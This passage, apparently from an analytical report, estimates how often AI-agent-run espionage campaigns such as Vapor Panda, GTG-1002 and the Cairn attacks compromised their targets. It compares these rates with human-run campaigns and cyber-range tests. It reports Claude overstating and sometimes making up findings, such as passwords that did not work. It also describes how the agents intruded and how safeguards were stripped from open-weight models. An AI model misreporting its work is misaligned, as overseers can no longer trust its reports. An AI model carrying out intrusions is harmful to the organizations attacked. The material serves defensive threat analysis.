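If 200 organizations were targeted, the nine with confirmed post-exploitation make up 4.5 percent. CrowdStrike wrote "more than 200", so this confirmed share is slightly lower, for example 4.1 percent of 220 organizations or 3.6 percent of 250. The success rate is the number of organizations actually compromised divided by the number actually attacked, and outsiders know neither number.

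The actual success rate is probably higher than the confirmed share. CrowdStrike could see only part of the campaign and probably missed some compromises. The agents also may not have reached every organization on the operator's list. If they attacked only 150, nine compromises would be a success rate of 6 percent.

The success rate calculated from the nine confirmed compromises is closer to a minimum, but the true rate could be lower. The group may have attacked other organizations through controllers that CrowdStrike never found, and a security company is more likely to learn of a break-in than of a failed attempt. If the agents attacked 400 organizations and got into 12, for example, the success rate would be 3 percent.

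### Other ways to divide the numbers

The published figures allow several other calculations, and the results are far apart.

| Calculation | Result | What would have to be true for this to be the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 200 | 4.5% | CrowdStrike confirmed every compromise, and the agents attacked all 200 |
| 15 of 200 | 7.5% | Six other reported victims come on top of the nine, and there were no more |
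| 9 of 21 | 43% | The 21 organizations whose treatment CrowdStrike described are typical, and the attacks on the other 12 failed |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | The 70 percent figure covers all the targets, and every probable intrusion was real |

The six extra victims in the second row are the Greek government body, two pharmaceutical companies and three telecommunications providers. The government body and the pharmaceutical companies may fall outside the nine if CrowdStrike counted only organizations with the BloodAlchemy backdoor. It is unclear whether the providers were compromised, because The Hacker News lists them only as targets. However, Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, wrote that the hackers had compromised telecommunications firms in the United States, the Philippines and Belgium. Baros (2026), in *Grèce : des pirates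 liés à la Chine ont lu les e-mails*, included the American and Belgian firms among the confirmed victims. Kapko gave a single list of "targets and confirmed victims", which makes the two groups easy to confuse.

If there was one provider in each country, the three providers and the six well-documented intrusions add up to nine. That could be a coincidence, but it suggests the providers may already be included in the nine. Either way, counting one more organization as a victim raises the success rate by only half a percentage point. The highest count these cases allow gives a rate of 7.5 percent, so the true rate depends much less on disputes over individual victims than on the roughly 180 organizations without a published outcome.

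The 43 percent figure leaves those organizations out. It comes from adding the nine to the 12 that faced password spraying or credential scanning, then dividing nine by 21. CrowdStrike presumably described these 21 because it had found notable activity there, so using them as the sample probably skews the estimated success rate upward. The calculation also counts all 12 as failures, although their outcomes are unpublished.

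The success rate based on the 70 percent figure depends on the share, q, of the roughly 131 moderate-confidence cases that were real intrusions. The number of compromised organizations is 9 + 131q. If four in five of these cases were real, the total is about 114, or 57 percent of 200. If half were real, it is about 75, or 37 percent. If one in five was real, it is about 35, or 18 percent, which is still about four times the confirmed share.

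### Allowing for missed compromises

A simple model can also estimate the total number of compromises from the nine confirmed ones. If investigators confirm a fraction d of all compromises, the total is 9/d.

| Share of compromises confirmed (d) | Organizations compromised (9/d) | Success rate if the agents attacked 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 18 | 9% |
| 20% | 45 | 22.5% |
| 6.4% | 140 | 70% |

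Nobody has measured d for this campaign. Even if we knew it exactly, the total number of compromises would still be quite uncertain, because luck affects which ones investigators find. If each compromise had a 20 percent chance of being confirmed, independently of the others, nine confirmed cases would be reasonably compatible with a total of about 25 to 80.

The last row shows that the nine and the 140 are consistent if CrowdStrike confirmed about one compromise in 16. That's low for a company that had the attackers' own transcripts. But if the 140 counts initial access and the nine counts post-exploitation, 6.4 percent would be the share of footholds that the group had developed. The figure would then reflect the attackers' priorities rather than CrowdStrike's detection rate, and CrowdStrike might have missed nothing.

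Capture-recapture is a standard way to estimate d. Ecologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease they have missed. It needs a second, independent list of victims. If another investigator found ten victims of Vapor Panda, and CrowdStrike had already confirmed two of them, that would suggest CrowdStrike confirms about 20 percent of victims, so its nine confirmed compromises would imply a true total of about 45. That total would be too low if both investigators tended to find the same conspicuous victims, as they probably would here.

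Greece at first appears to offer the start of such a second list. At the end of November, news broke that hackers had attacked the Greek foreign and justice ministries. *China-Linked Hackers Breached Greece's Foreign Ministry, Cyber Chief Says* (Carassava, 2026) reported that the country's top cybersecurity official had acknowledged that a Chinese state-linked group broke into the foreign ministry and accessed data on diplomats and staff. No other government is publicly known to have come so close to confirming part of the campaign. Baros identifies the group as Vapor Panda and describes the same route that CrowdStrike did, through authentication keys from 2022.

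However, according to Baros, a third party warned the ministries about the intrusion. iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026) relays Greek reports that this was CrowdStrike, but cautions that the ministry attacks match CrowdStrike's account less closely than they seem to. If CrowdStrike warned the ministries, the case isn't an independent discovery and can't help to estimate what CrowdStrike missed. It might still change the count slightly, because CrowdStrike described one Greek government body and the press names two ministries. If the group entered both and CrowdStrike counted only one, the confirmed total would rise to ten, or 5 percent.

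### Why a confidence interval doesn't help much

Statisticians usually report a proportion with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sample. For small counts a good choice is the interval that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Its formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 0.045, n is the number of organizations, 200, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 5.36 percent plus or minus 2.97 percentage points, or about 2.4 to 8.3 percent. The middle of the range is higher than 4.5 percent because Wilson's method pulls small proportions slightly towards one half. This avoids the negative values that the simpler textbook formula can give.

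Giving the success rate as "between 2.4 and 8.3 percent" would be misleading, although the arithmetic is right. The interval assumes that the 200 targets were a random sample from a larger population, but the operator chose them. The calculation also counts every organization without a confirmed compromise as a failure, though CrowdStrike doesn't know how every attack ended. If CrowdStrike found evidence of post-exploitation at eight of those organizations, the share would rise to 8.5 percent, above the top of the interval.

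A larger sample wouldn't solve this. With 90 confirmed compromises among 2,000 targets, the share would still be 4.5 percent and the interval would shrink to between 3.7 and 5.5 percent, but the outcomes of most attacks could be just as unknown as before. The attacks also weren't independent, since ministries of one government may share a mail system and be compromised together.

The interval is of some use because it shows that nine successes in 200 are too few to estimate precisely how often the same agents would succeed against similar targets, even if CrowdStrike had seen every attack and every outcome. It is therefore a mistake to read much into the difference between 4 and 6 percent.

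### One average for very different targets

Any single rate also combines organizations that were easy to enter with others that were nearly impossible. The published cases provide slight evidence of this. The Hacker News' list of notable targets appears to include five foreign ministries, and Bot Mutiny reports extensive intrusions at two and a likely compromise at a third. The rate for these ministries would be 40 percent, or 60 percent with the likely compromise included, far more than 4.5 percent. But five is a small sample, and CrowdStrike may have considered some of these ministries notable because the group got in.

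Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 200 targets still accept old leaked keys and the other 180 have changed theirs. The agents enter 14 of the 20, or 70 percent, and four of the 180, or about 2 percent. Overall they enter 18 of 200, or 9 percent, but no organization in the example faces a risk close to 9 percent. If the operator next picks 100 targets of each kind, the agents will enter about 72 at the same rates, and the average will rise to 36 percent even though the agents have not improved.

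Uneven detection would distort the success rates further. Organizations that change their keys are probably also more likely to pay for monitoring. Suppose that in the invented example, investigators confirm all four compromises in the careful group but only five of the 14 in the other. They would report nine confirmed compromises, as CrowdStrike did, and the rate for organizations with old keys would appear to be 25 percent instead of 70. Dividing nine by an overall d of 50 percent gives the right total, 18, but doesn't show that all nine missed compromises were at organizations with old keys.

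### What range is defensible?

For the organizations on CrowdStrike's list, both ends of the possible range look unlikely. A success rate below 10 percent would mean fewer than 20 compromises among 200, and CrowdStrike would have confirmed nearly half of them or more within about two days of the end of the period it covered. That is possible, given the transcripts, but it would be impressive. A rate of 70 percent would require nearly all of the moderate-confidence cases to be real. The rate of initial access is probably somewhere in between, and the rate of post-exploitation is probably nearer the low end, because some footholds may have gone unused.

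The confirmed share was just under 4.5 percent, but the success rate may have been anywhere from about 4 to 70 percent, and the evidence doesn't justify a single best estimate within that range. The top of the range depends on CrowdStrike's unexplained estimate of probable intrusions.

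## Compare the campaign with others

Nine confirmed compromises among more than 200 targets could be a good result for an espionage group or a poor one, depending on what other groups achieve. Investigators have published figures for several other campaigns, but most of them counted something different. Comparing two success rates is fair only under four conditions:

- Both counts of successes refer to the same stage of an intrusion. A working password is a much smaller achievement than a backdoor that lasts for months.
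- Somebody knows how many organizations the attackers tried to enter. Without that number there is nothing to divide by.
- The targets are similar. A foreign ministry usually has better defenses than a small charity.
- The periods are similar in both length and date. Attackers with more time get into more places, and AI models improved a great deal between 2025 and late 2026.

No two of the campaigns below meet all four conditions, but some can still be used to compare reach, which requires only a count of targets.

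### Claude against about thirty organizations

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, a harness that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands, to attack roughly 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, a mix similar to Vapor Panda's.

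A human gave the agents each target, and they mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example of this sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, mostly reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Once inside, the agents tested stolen passwords on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

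Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions" among 30 targets, but its report doesn't give the number. Three would be a success rate of 10 percent, and six would be 20 percent. Suppose the agents' real chance against each target was 4.5 percent, the same as Vapor Panda's confirmed share, and that the attacks were independent. Three or more successes would still happen by luck in about 15 percent of such campaigns, but five or more in only about 1 percent. The two campaigns' success rates could therefore be similar or clearly different, depending on what Anthropic means by a handful.

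Even if the exact number of successes were known, dividing it by 30 could understate the success rate, because the attackers may not have completed an attempt on every target. The operators decided, target by target, whether the agents could go from exploring to breaking in, so the agents never tried to enter any organization where the operators held back. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts as it found them over the ten days after detection, which cut off any attacks still in progress that relied on Claude. Nobody is known to have interrupted Vapor Panda in this way during its 11 days.

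Anthropic probably had a better view of the attempts than CrowdStrike did. An AI company can examine the requests from every account it identifies, whereas Vapor Panda's controller exposed its files only some of the time. But Anthropic couldn't see anything the group did without Claude, so it may have missed some successes.

The agents' claims also needed checking, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. A count based on the agents' reports would have been higher, perhaps much higher, than the handful that Anthropic validated. The estimate of roughly 140 compromises by Vapor Panda may have the same weakness.

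### Ten successes with Cairn

The highest success rate for which both numbers are public comes from a campaign that used Cairn, another open-source framework for AI penetration testing. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) presents the findings of the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, sets out the figures. (Zeljka Zorz, who wrote about Vapor Panda, works for the same publication.)

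Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026. They gained unauthorized access or took data at ten. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that they were collecting intelligence for China, and believes that one operator or a small team ran everything. The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The model then chose and ran actions one at a time, recording each result, until it reached the goal or ran out of options, or until the operator stopped it.

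Ten of 19 is 53 percent. The true rate may be a little lower because, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), the researchers couldn't link every operation to a specific target. But if each operation had only one target, there were at most 25 organizations, and ten successes among 25 would still be 40 percent.

Luck can't explain the difference between this rate and 4.5 percent. If the Cairn agents had a 4.5 percent chance at each of 19 independent targets, the probability of ten or more successes would be about two in a billion. Either the campaigns or the way investigators counted must have differed.

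One difference is the definition of success. Unit 42's ten cases include any organization where the attackers gained access or took data. In one, an open registration page connected to a defense-policy program exposed about 500 user records. The attackers may never have got beyond that website, and it isn't clear that CrowdStrike would have counted a similar case as post-exploitation. By contrast, nearly any investigator would count the attack on one semiconductor company, where the attackers guessed a password, created administrator accounts and obtained lasting access. If only half of the ten cases were that serious, the rate would be 26 percent, still almost six times Vapor Panda's confirmed share.

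The targets also differed. Seven of the 19 organizations belonged to the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defense or defense policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. The others included a teachers' union, where the framework logged access to more than a million member records. Unions and human rights groups often have small security budgets. Foreign ministries should be harder to break into, though Vapor Panda's Greek case shows that they aren't always.

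The Cairn attackers could also give each organization more attention. Their operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. They ran 13 on GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the other 12 on two versions of DeepSeek. When an attack with the weaker DeepSeek model failed, they appear to have tried again with the stronger one. An organization that repelled one attack but not the next counts as a success among the ten, so the success rate per organization can be higher than the rate per operation.

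Somebody had collected remote-access addresses and shared passwords for one semiconductor equipment supplier before the agent started. The operator in Vapor Panda's Greek intrusion did something similar with old leaked keys. We don't know how many attacks in either campaign had such help, but it could easily change a success rate more than a better model would.

Much of the gap, however, is most likely due to the quality of the records. Unit 42 counted operations that had run, and at least some of its findings came from the framework's own logs. In Vapor Panda's confirmed share, the roughly 180 organizations without a published outcome count as failures, so the share would be low even if the agents were very good.

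The Cairn result makes the 70 percent estimate for Vapor Panda somewhat easier to believe. Both figures seem to count any successful entry, and the Cairn figure of 53 percent shows that agents can get into about half the organizations on a list. It doesn't show that they could maintain that rate on a list ten times as long.

Vapor Panda's campaign is unusually large among agent-run campaigns with a published number of targets. It had more than 200 targets in 11 days. The Cairn attackers tried to break into 19 organizations within two weeks, so Vapor Panda's pace was about 13 times as high. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets in all.

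### Campaigns without a known number of attempts

The theft of data from South Korean lenders is closer to Vapor Panda's campaign in its tools and dates, because the attacker used ARTEX in late September and early October 2026. CrowdStrike found the infrastructure behind the theft and, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. ARTEX, running mostly on a DeepSeek model, found weaknesses and broke into a service that let brokers check on loan applications at one bank and a system that supported employees' mobile work at another.

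Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacks affected at least five lenders. Coker wrote that the total number of affected organizations was unconfirmed, and nobody is known to have published the number attacked. Five successes would be a rate of 50 percent if the attacker tried ten lenders, but 5 percent if it tried 100. CrowdStrike had files from the attacker's servers, including ARTEX configurations and session histories, so it may be able to work out how many the attacker tried.

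Counting people instead of organizations doesn't help the comparison, because the total mostly reflects how many customers' records two systems held. The FBI said the attacker took data on about 67,000 people. Nearly all of them were affected by breaches that two lenders reported, Shinhan Bank (25,000) and Yegaram Savings Bank (40,000).

Weak security seems to have contributed to the Korean breaches. The headline of Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, sums up CrowdStrike's view. If that view is right, these lenders may have been easier targets than one would expect of lenders, and a compromise rate calculated from this campaign wouldn't apply to banks in general.

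*Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes Amazon's report of 13 November 2026, which concerns several criminal campaigns. The criminals used ARTEX to steal keys that give access to AI models, then used those keys to run their own agents. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, adds that they could use this access to find more keys without paying for the computing. She doesn't say how many organizations were attacked or entered. A count of stolen keys wouldn't show this either, because one company can have hundreds of keys, and some may be in public code, where an agent can collect them without breaking into anything.

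A much-quoted figure from Google has the same problem. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) relays Google's finding that a criminal group used a system of several agents to harvest thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. This is strong evidence of speed, but the credentials could come from thousands of organizations or a few dozen, and the figure doesn't include the failures.

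Zeljka Zorz reports that in the attacks on educational institutions that Kaspersky investigated, the operators broke in by hand through a database server and only later installed an agent run with a framework called CyberStrikeAI. The agent secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it spread to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

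The chance that an attack ends in control of a network is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over once inside. Kaspersky's case concerns only the second step, and it doesn't give a success rate for that step because the account doesn't include the number of institutions where the agent tried and failed. The case isn't comparable to Vapor Panda's nine compromises, most or all of which presumably began with agents breaking in.

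McCarthy and Ramati (2026), researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, come closer to counting attempts in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*. They tied activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November to a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester, with confidence that varied by organization. They describe one success in detail, in which the agents used stolen credentials to reach private code and ended with full control of a group of the victim's servers. They don't say how many other attempts succeeded, so their paper doesn't provide enough information to calculate a success rate.

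Investigators could perhaps estimate the number of attempts from the task numbers in the operator's framework, which kept rising from victim to victim. Allied statisticians used a similar method during the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If investigators see k different numbers and the highest is m, the estimated total is m + m/k − 1. With 20 numbers and a highest value of 4,000, that would be 4,199 tasks. The method assumes that the count starts at one and that the numbers seen are a random sample. It would also count tasks rather than organizations, and one attack can involve a great many tasks. Still, the estimate would be a better basis for a denominator than a list of known victims.

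### Why a single intrusion doesn't give a rate

Many reports about AI agents describe a single victim, such as the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. Unit 42 described an attacker whose agents stole a company's cloud keys and then used the company's AI systems for further attacks. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* covers an intrusion involving four cloud accounts over 16 days. Sabin mentions attacks on the developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack.

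We can't learn from these cases how often agents succeed, because victims and security companies have far more reason to write about a break-in than about a failed login. We would expect to see a report of one success whether agents succeed often or hardly ever. The probability of at least one success is 87 percent if agents attack 200 organizations with a 1 percent chance against each, and 97 percent if they attack five with a 50 percent chance against each.

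Collecting more such reports doesn't solve the problem, because they leave out failed attacks. McCarthy and Ramati linked nine incidents in October and found that companies had disclosed another 20 related ones in about three weeks. They call this "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks", and they may well be right. But the number of reported successes could also grow because attackers try more organizations or defenders get better at recognizing the traces agents leave, as well as because agents improve.

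Single cases are still useful for showing what agents can do, how quickly they do it and which defenses stop them. In the Unit 42 case, the attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but a rule against unapproved code changes prevented it. A count of compromised organizations would include this intrusion as a success, even though one of the attacker's aims failed.

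### Campaigns without reported AI agents

To judge whether agents do better than people, we also need figures for people. CrowdStrike says in its 2026 report on threats to technology companies that password spraying by Murky Panda, another China-linked group, "impacted more than 340 U.S.-based entities". It isn't clear what that number means, and CrowdStrike's statement doesn't mention AI agents.

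"Impacted" could mean at least three things here:

- The group tried passwords against accounts at more than 340 organizations. The figure would then be comparable with the more than 200 targets of Vapor Panda.
- At least one password worked at each of them. It would then be a count of initial access, comparable with the estimate of 140.
- The group went on to do something inside each organization, as Vapor Panda did at nine.

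The first meaning seems the most likely. CrowdStrike gives the figure right after stating that Chinese groups targeted technology more than any other industry, and a count of targets would support that statement. A security company that knew of 340 break-ins by one group would probably call them compromises. But a few failed guesses have hardly any impact on an organization, so the word is a strange choice if nothing more happened. Without a definition, the 340 can't be used as a count of successful break-ins.

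If the figure does count targets, it shows that a group can reach hundreds of organizations without agents. Password spraying is easy to automate with ordinary software, whereas ARTEX's agents adapt their attack to each organization. The two campaigns could therefore have similar numbers of targets but put very different amounts of work into each one.

In October 2021, before attackers had AI agents of this kind, Microsoft published the numbers of both attempts and successes for an espionage campaign by Nobelium, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020. The campaign targeted companies that resell and manage cloud services. Microsoft had notified more than 140 of them since May that they were targets, and believed that Nobelium had compromised as many as 14, a success rate of at most about 10 percent.

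Microsoft's figures are probably the closest comparison from a human-run campaign, since they also give the number of organizations compromised out of the number targeted. They have a clear advantage in that Microsoft runs the services its customers log in to, so it can see failed logins that CrowdStrike's endpoint sensors would miss. But the campaign had been going on for about five months, its targets were all in one industry, and Microsoft may have needed less evidence to believe a company was compromised than CrowdStrike needed to confirm post-exploitation.

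Microsoft also gave a wider figure for Nobelium's success rate, "in the low single digits", after telling 609 customers between 1 July and 19 October 2021 that the group had attacked them a total of 22,868 times. That rate could refer to attacks or customers. At 2 percent, it would mean about 457 successful attacks or about 12 compromised customers. Even a low success rate per attack could therefore mean that most of the customers were compromised.

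Microsoft's count of 609 customers attacked by Nobelium over 111 days averages between five and six a day, against about 18 a day for Vapor Panda. That suggests that agents helped Vapor Panda attack unusually quickly, but the comparison is rough. Nobelium attacked the same customers repeatedly, and its daily average might have been higher over a busy 11 days.

### Do agents succeed more often than human teams?

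| Campaign | Known attempts | Known successes | What counted as a success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda with ARTEX | More than 200 organizations | Nine | Confirmed post-exploitation | CrowdStrike |
| GTG-1002 with Claude | Roughly 30 organizations | "A handful" | An intrusion that Anthropic validated | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group with Cairn | 25 operations, at least 19 organizations | Ten organizations | Unauthorized access or data taken | Mirko Zorz |
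| South Korean lenders, ARTEX | Unknown | At least five | The attack "affected" the lender | Lee |
| Criminals in Amazon's report, ARTEX | Unknown | Unknown | Theft of access to AI models | Sabin |
| Educational institutions, CyberStrikeAI | Unknown | Unknown | Control of administrator accounts, after humans broke in | Zeljka Zorz |
| ARTEX-Harvester | More than a dozen organizations | At least one | Full control of a group of servers | McCarthy and Ramati |
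| Murky Panda, no agents reported | More than 340, if "impacted" means attacked | Unknown | Undefined | CrowdStrike |
| Nobelium, before such agents | More than 140 companies | As many as 14 | Microsoft believed the company was compromised | Microsoft |

The evidence can't show whether agents succeed more or less often than human teams. Vapor Panda's success rate of 4.5 percent is lower than Nobelium's 10 percent, while Cairn's 53 percent is higher, but these comparisons aren't fair because the investigators counted different stages and the targets and periods differed. The agent-run campaigns' rates also differ more from one another than Vapor Panda's does from Nobelium's, so any effect of using agents is hard to separate from other causes.

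It isn't obvious which campaigns should count as automated. People supplied the Cairn agents with passwords and Vapor Panda's agents with leaked keys, and they carried out the whole break-in at the educational institutions Kaspersky reported on. Nobelium presumably used ordinary software to send many of its 22,868 attacks.

A better comparison would follow one group before and after it adopted agents, since at least its mission and many of its human skills would stay the same. Vapor Panda is a good candidate because CrowdStrike may have several years of records of its intrusions from before it used AI. CrowdStrike would need to know both how many organizations the group attacked in those years and how many it entered, and would have to allow for the change in targets.

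## Separate the number of attempts from the chance of success

A group that uses AI agents can compromise more organizations than a human team without having a higher success rate, simply by attacking more of them. The expected number of compromises, E, is the number of organizations the group attacks, N, multiplied by its average chance of getting into one, p:

E = N × p

For 200 attempts at 4.5 percent, E is nine. A team with time for only 20 attempts would need a success rate of 45 percent to match that. (The 4.5 percent is Vapor Panda's confirmed share, which is convenient for an example but probably lower than the true rate.)

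The equation still holds if some targets are easier to enter than others, or if some share systems. These differences only affect how far the actual number of compromises is likely to be from the expected number. If the 200 attacks were independent and equally difficult, the group would compromise between four and 15 organizations about 95 percent of the time. Shared systems would make that range wider.

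A group that increases its attempts from 20 to 200 will compromise more organizations as long as its success rate falls by less than a factor of ten. Suppose human operators got into five of 20 organizations, or 25 percent. Agents with a success rate of only 3 percent would get into six of 200. The human team could also never compromise more than 20 organizations, however skilled it is. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that agents make little difference.

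An attempt here is everything the agents try against one organization. An operator can use extra speed to attack new organizations, which raises the number of attempts (N), or to try more routes into the same one, which raises the chance that an attempt succeeds (p). If each route had a 4.5 percent chance of working and the routes were independent, trying ten of them would give a 37 percent chance of getting in. The real gain is probably smaller, because an organization careful enough to close one route has often closed others.

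### What the equation leaves out

E counts every compromised organization once, regardless of its value to the attackers. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) describes an attack on a company that serves Flemish municipalities. According to the security company Secutec, an attacker using an AI agent stole data on residents and employees of 82 municipalities. This attack would add one to E, the same as a break-in at a single small town hall.

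E also doesn't measure depth of access. Even under a strict definition such as confirmed post-exploitation, reading one employee's mail adds one to E, and so does controlling every administrator account.

The equation also leaves out how long the intruders stay. If defenders removed nine backdoors after two days each, the group would have had 18 days of access in total. One backdoor left in place for a year would give it 365 days. Vapor Panda could easily be better off with the single backdoor, but a criminal who only wants to copy a customer database may need no more than an hour.

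The breach of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) in September shows that an early alert doesn't always shorten an intrusion. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the institute's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in. The institute relies largely on volunteers, and the first one to look at the alert did so more than seven hours later. The defenders contained the attacker late the following evening.

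### How many attempts agents make possible

People usually explain how Vapor Panda reached more than 200 targets in 11 days by comparing the agents' 1,500 commands an hour with a person's 40. Both figures come from Kapko's interview with Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike. Kapko wrote that intruders working by hand typically ran up to 40 commands an hour in the activity CrowdStrike had tracked for 15 years. Trent, who relayed both numbers, calls 40 the "historical hands-on-keyboard ceiling", which is slightly stronger than Kapko's "typically".

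The ratio of 1,500 to 40, about 38, doesn't show how much faster the agents attacked each organization, because it isn't clear whether the 1,500 commands belong to one intrusion or to everything the controller was doing. If the agents spread them evenly over 200 targets, each target would receive 7.5 an hour, less than a fifth of what one person can type. The two numbers also aren't directly comparable, since 40 is the top of a typical range and 1,500 is a level that ARTEX can exceed.

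Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers, made a separate measurement. Its *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour in intrusions that used ARTEX, nearly seven times the human figure. Huntress may have counted activity at one victim while CrowdStrike counted a whole controller, which would explain much of the difference between their figures. Kapko also reports a request as often as every ten seconds, or up to 360 an hour. This fits with 1,500 commands if each request led to about four commands or if several agents kept up that pace at once.

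The number of commands is a rough measure of work. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes ARTEX as going through every account and entry point it finds in turn. A skilled intruder would skip most of these. So the agents probably don't accomplish 38 times as much in an hour, although they can keep working while the operator sleeps.

Attempts seem to be increasing among other groups as well. CrowdStrike had counted 126 attacks by hostile AI agents in October with a day of the month left, nearly three times its September count of roughly 45. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

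### What one intrusion costs

Vapor Panda's planner agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, according to The Hacker News. Late in 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens, or $0.028 if its servers had recently processed the same text and kept the result. At those rates, the input would cost between about $39 and $392. Much of it was repetition, so the lower rate could apply to most of the total.

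| Share of input at the lower rate | Cost of 1.4 billion tokens at late-2025 prices |
|---|---|
| None | $392 |
| Half | $216 |
| 90 percent | $74 |
| All | $39 |

These are estimates of scale only, because the prices are a year old and Vapor Panda may have used a newer DeepSeek model or bought access through another company. At $1 per million tokens, the cost would be $1,400. The calculation also assumes that DeepSeek did all the planning. It leaves out the text the models wrote, the worker agents' tokens, the subscription to the second model, servers, and salaries. Criminals who steal access to AI models, as some ARTEX users have done, don't pay for the tokens.

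If planning had cost $392 for each of 200 targets, the total would have been $78,400. The real total was probably much lower, since CrowdStrike presumably singled out this intrusion for its size. A state-linked group could afford even $78,400.

The operator's time is more likely to limit the number of attempts. In Anthropic's GTG-1002 example, the human spent at most ten minutes. At ten minutes each, 200 organizations would take one person about 33 hours, or three hours a day for 11 days. A deep intrusion would take longer, because the operator has to read findings and redirect the agents, but most attempts don't get that far. One person could plausibly supervise a campaign of this size, though there may have been more than one operator.

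### Tests with a known number of attempts

Researchers who test agents on their own systems know exactly how many attempts they made. The Dutch NCSC published a report on ARTEX on 27 November that included two such tests, which YAC News describes. The researchers connected ARTEX to a version of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 model without its safety restrictions, then told ARTEX to deface each target.

The easier target was a training website built with deliberate flaws. ARTEX got past the login and defaced the site in about a minute, for less than €0.20. The other was a server running GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their source code. The researchers had installed a two-month-old release with publicly known vulnerabilities, and ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2.

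The researchers measured the 35 minutes from when the exact version of GitLab was known, so the figure excludes the time needed to identify it, which ARTEX struggled to do. In a real attack, agents may have to identify the version themselves, and if they get it wrong, they could try to exploit flaws the server doesn't have. The €2 covers only the charge for the AI model.

A 100 percent success rate on two targets is no reason to expect ARTEX to enter every GitLab server, because the NCSC chose a release that it knew to be vulnerable. The NCSC also calls its set-up simple, and says that existing security measures still work and that results in real attacks are mixed. The test is good evidence that an agent can exploit a known weakness quickly and for very little money.

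Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a much harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. Zero Energy represents a company network with fairly strong security controls. AISI didn't plant a route through it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company. The first model to complete even that range was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

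OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, after the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

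The test was easier than an attack on a similar company would be, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the result doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company, which seems right.

All 12 runs were also against the same network, Zero Energy. By Wilson's method, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true chance as low as about 76 percent, but that is the chance of solving Zero Energy again. An agent that always succeeded on half of all company networks and never on the rest could produce the same result. One run on each of 12 different networks would give a better estimate of p.

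Vapor Panda mainly used DeepSeek rather than either Astra model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

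Vapor Panda's DeepSeek agents therefore probably could not have solved a network like Zero Energy in October. The group's other model is unidentified and could have been stronger, but it was a commercial service, so it probably had some safeguards. If the gap stays at four to seven months, by about mid-2027 anyone may be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy.

### Why test results don't give real success rates

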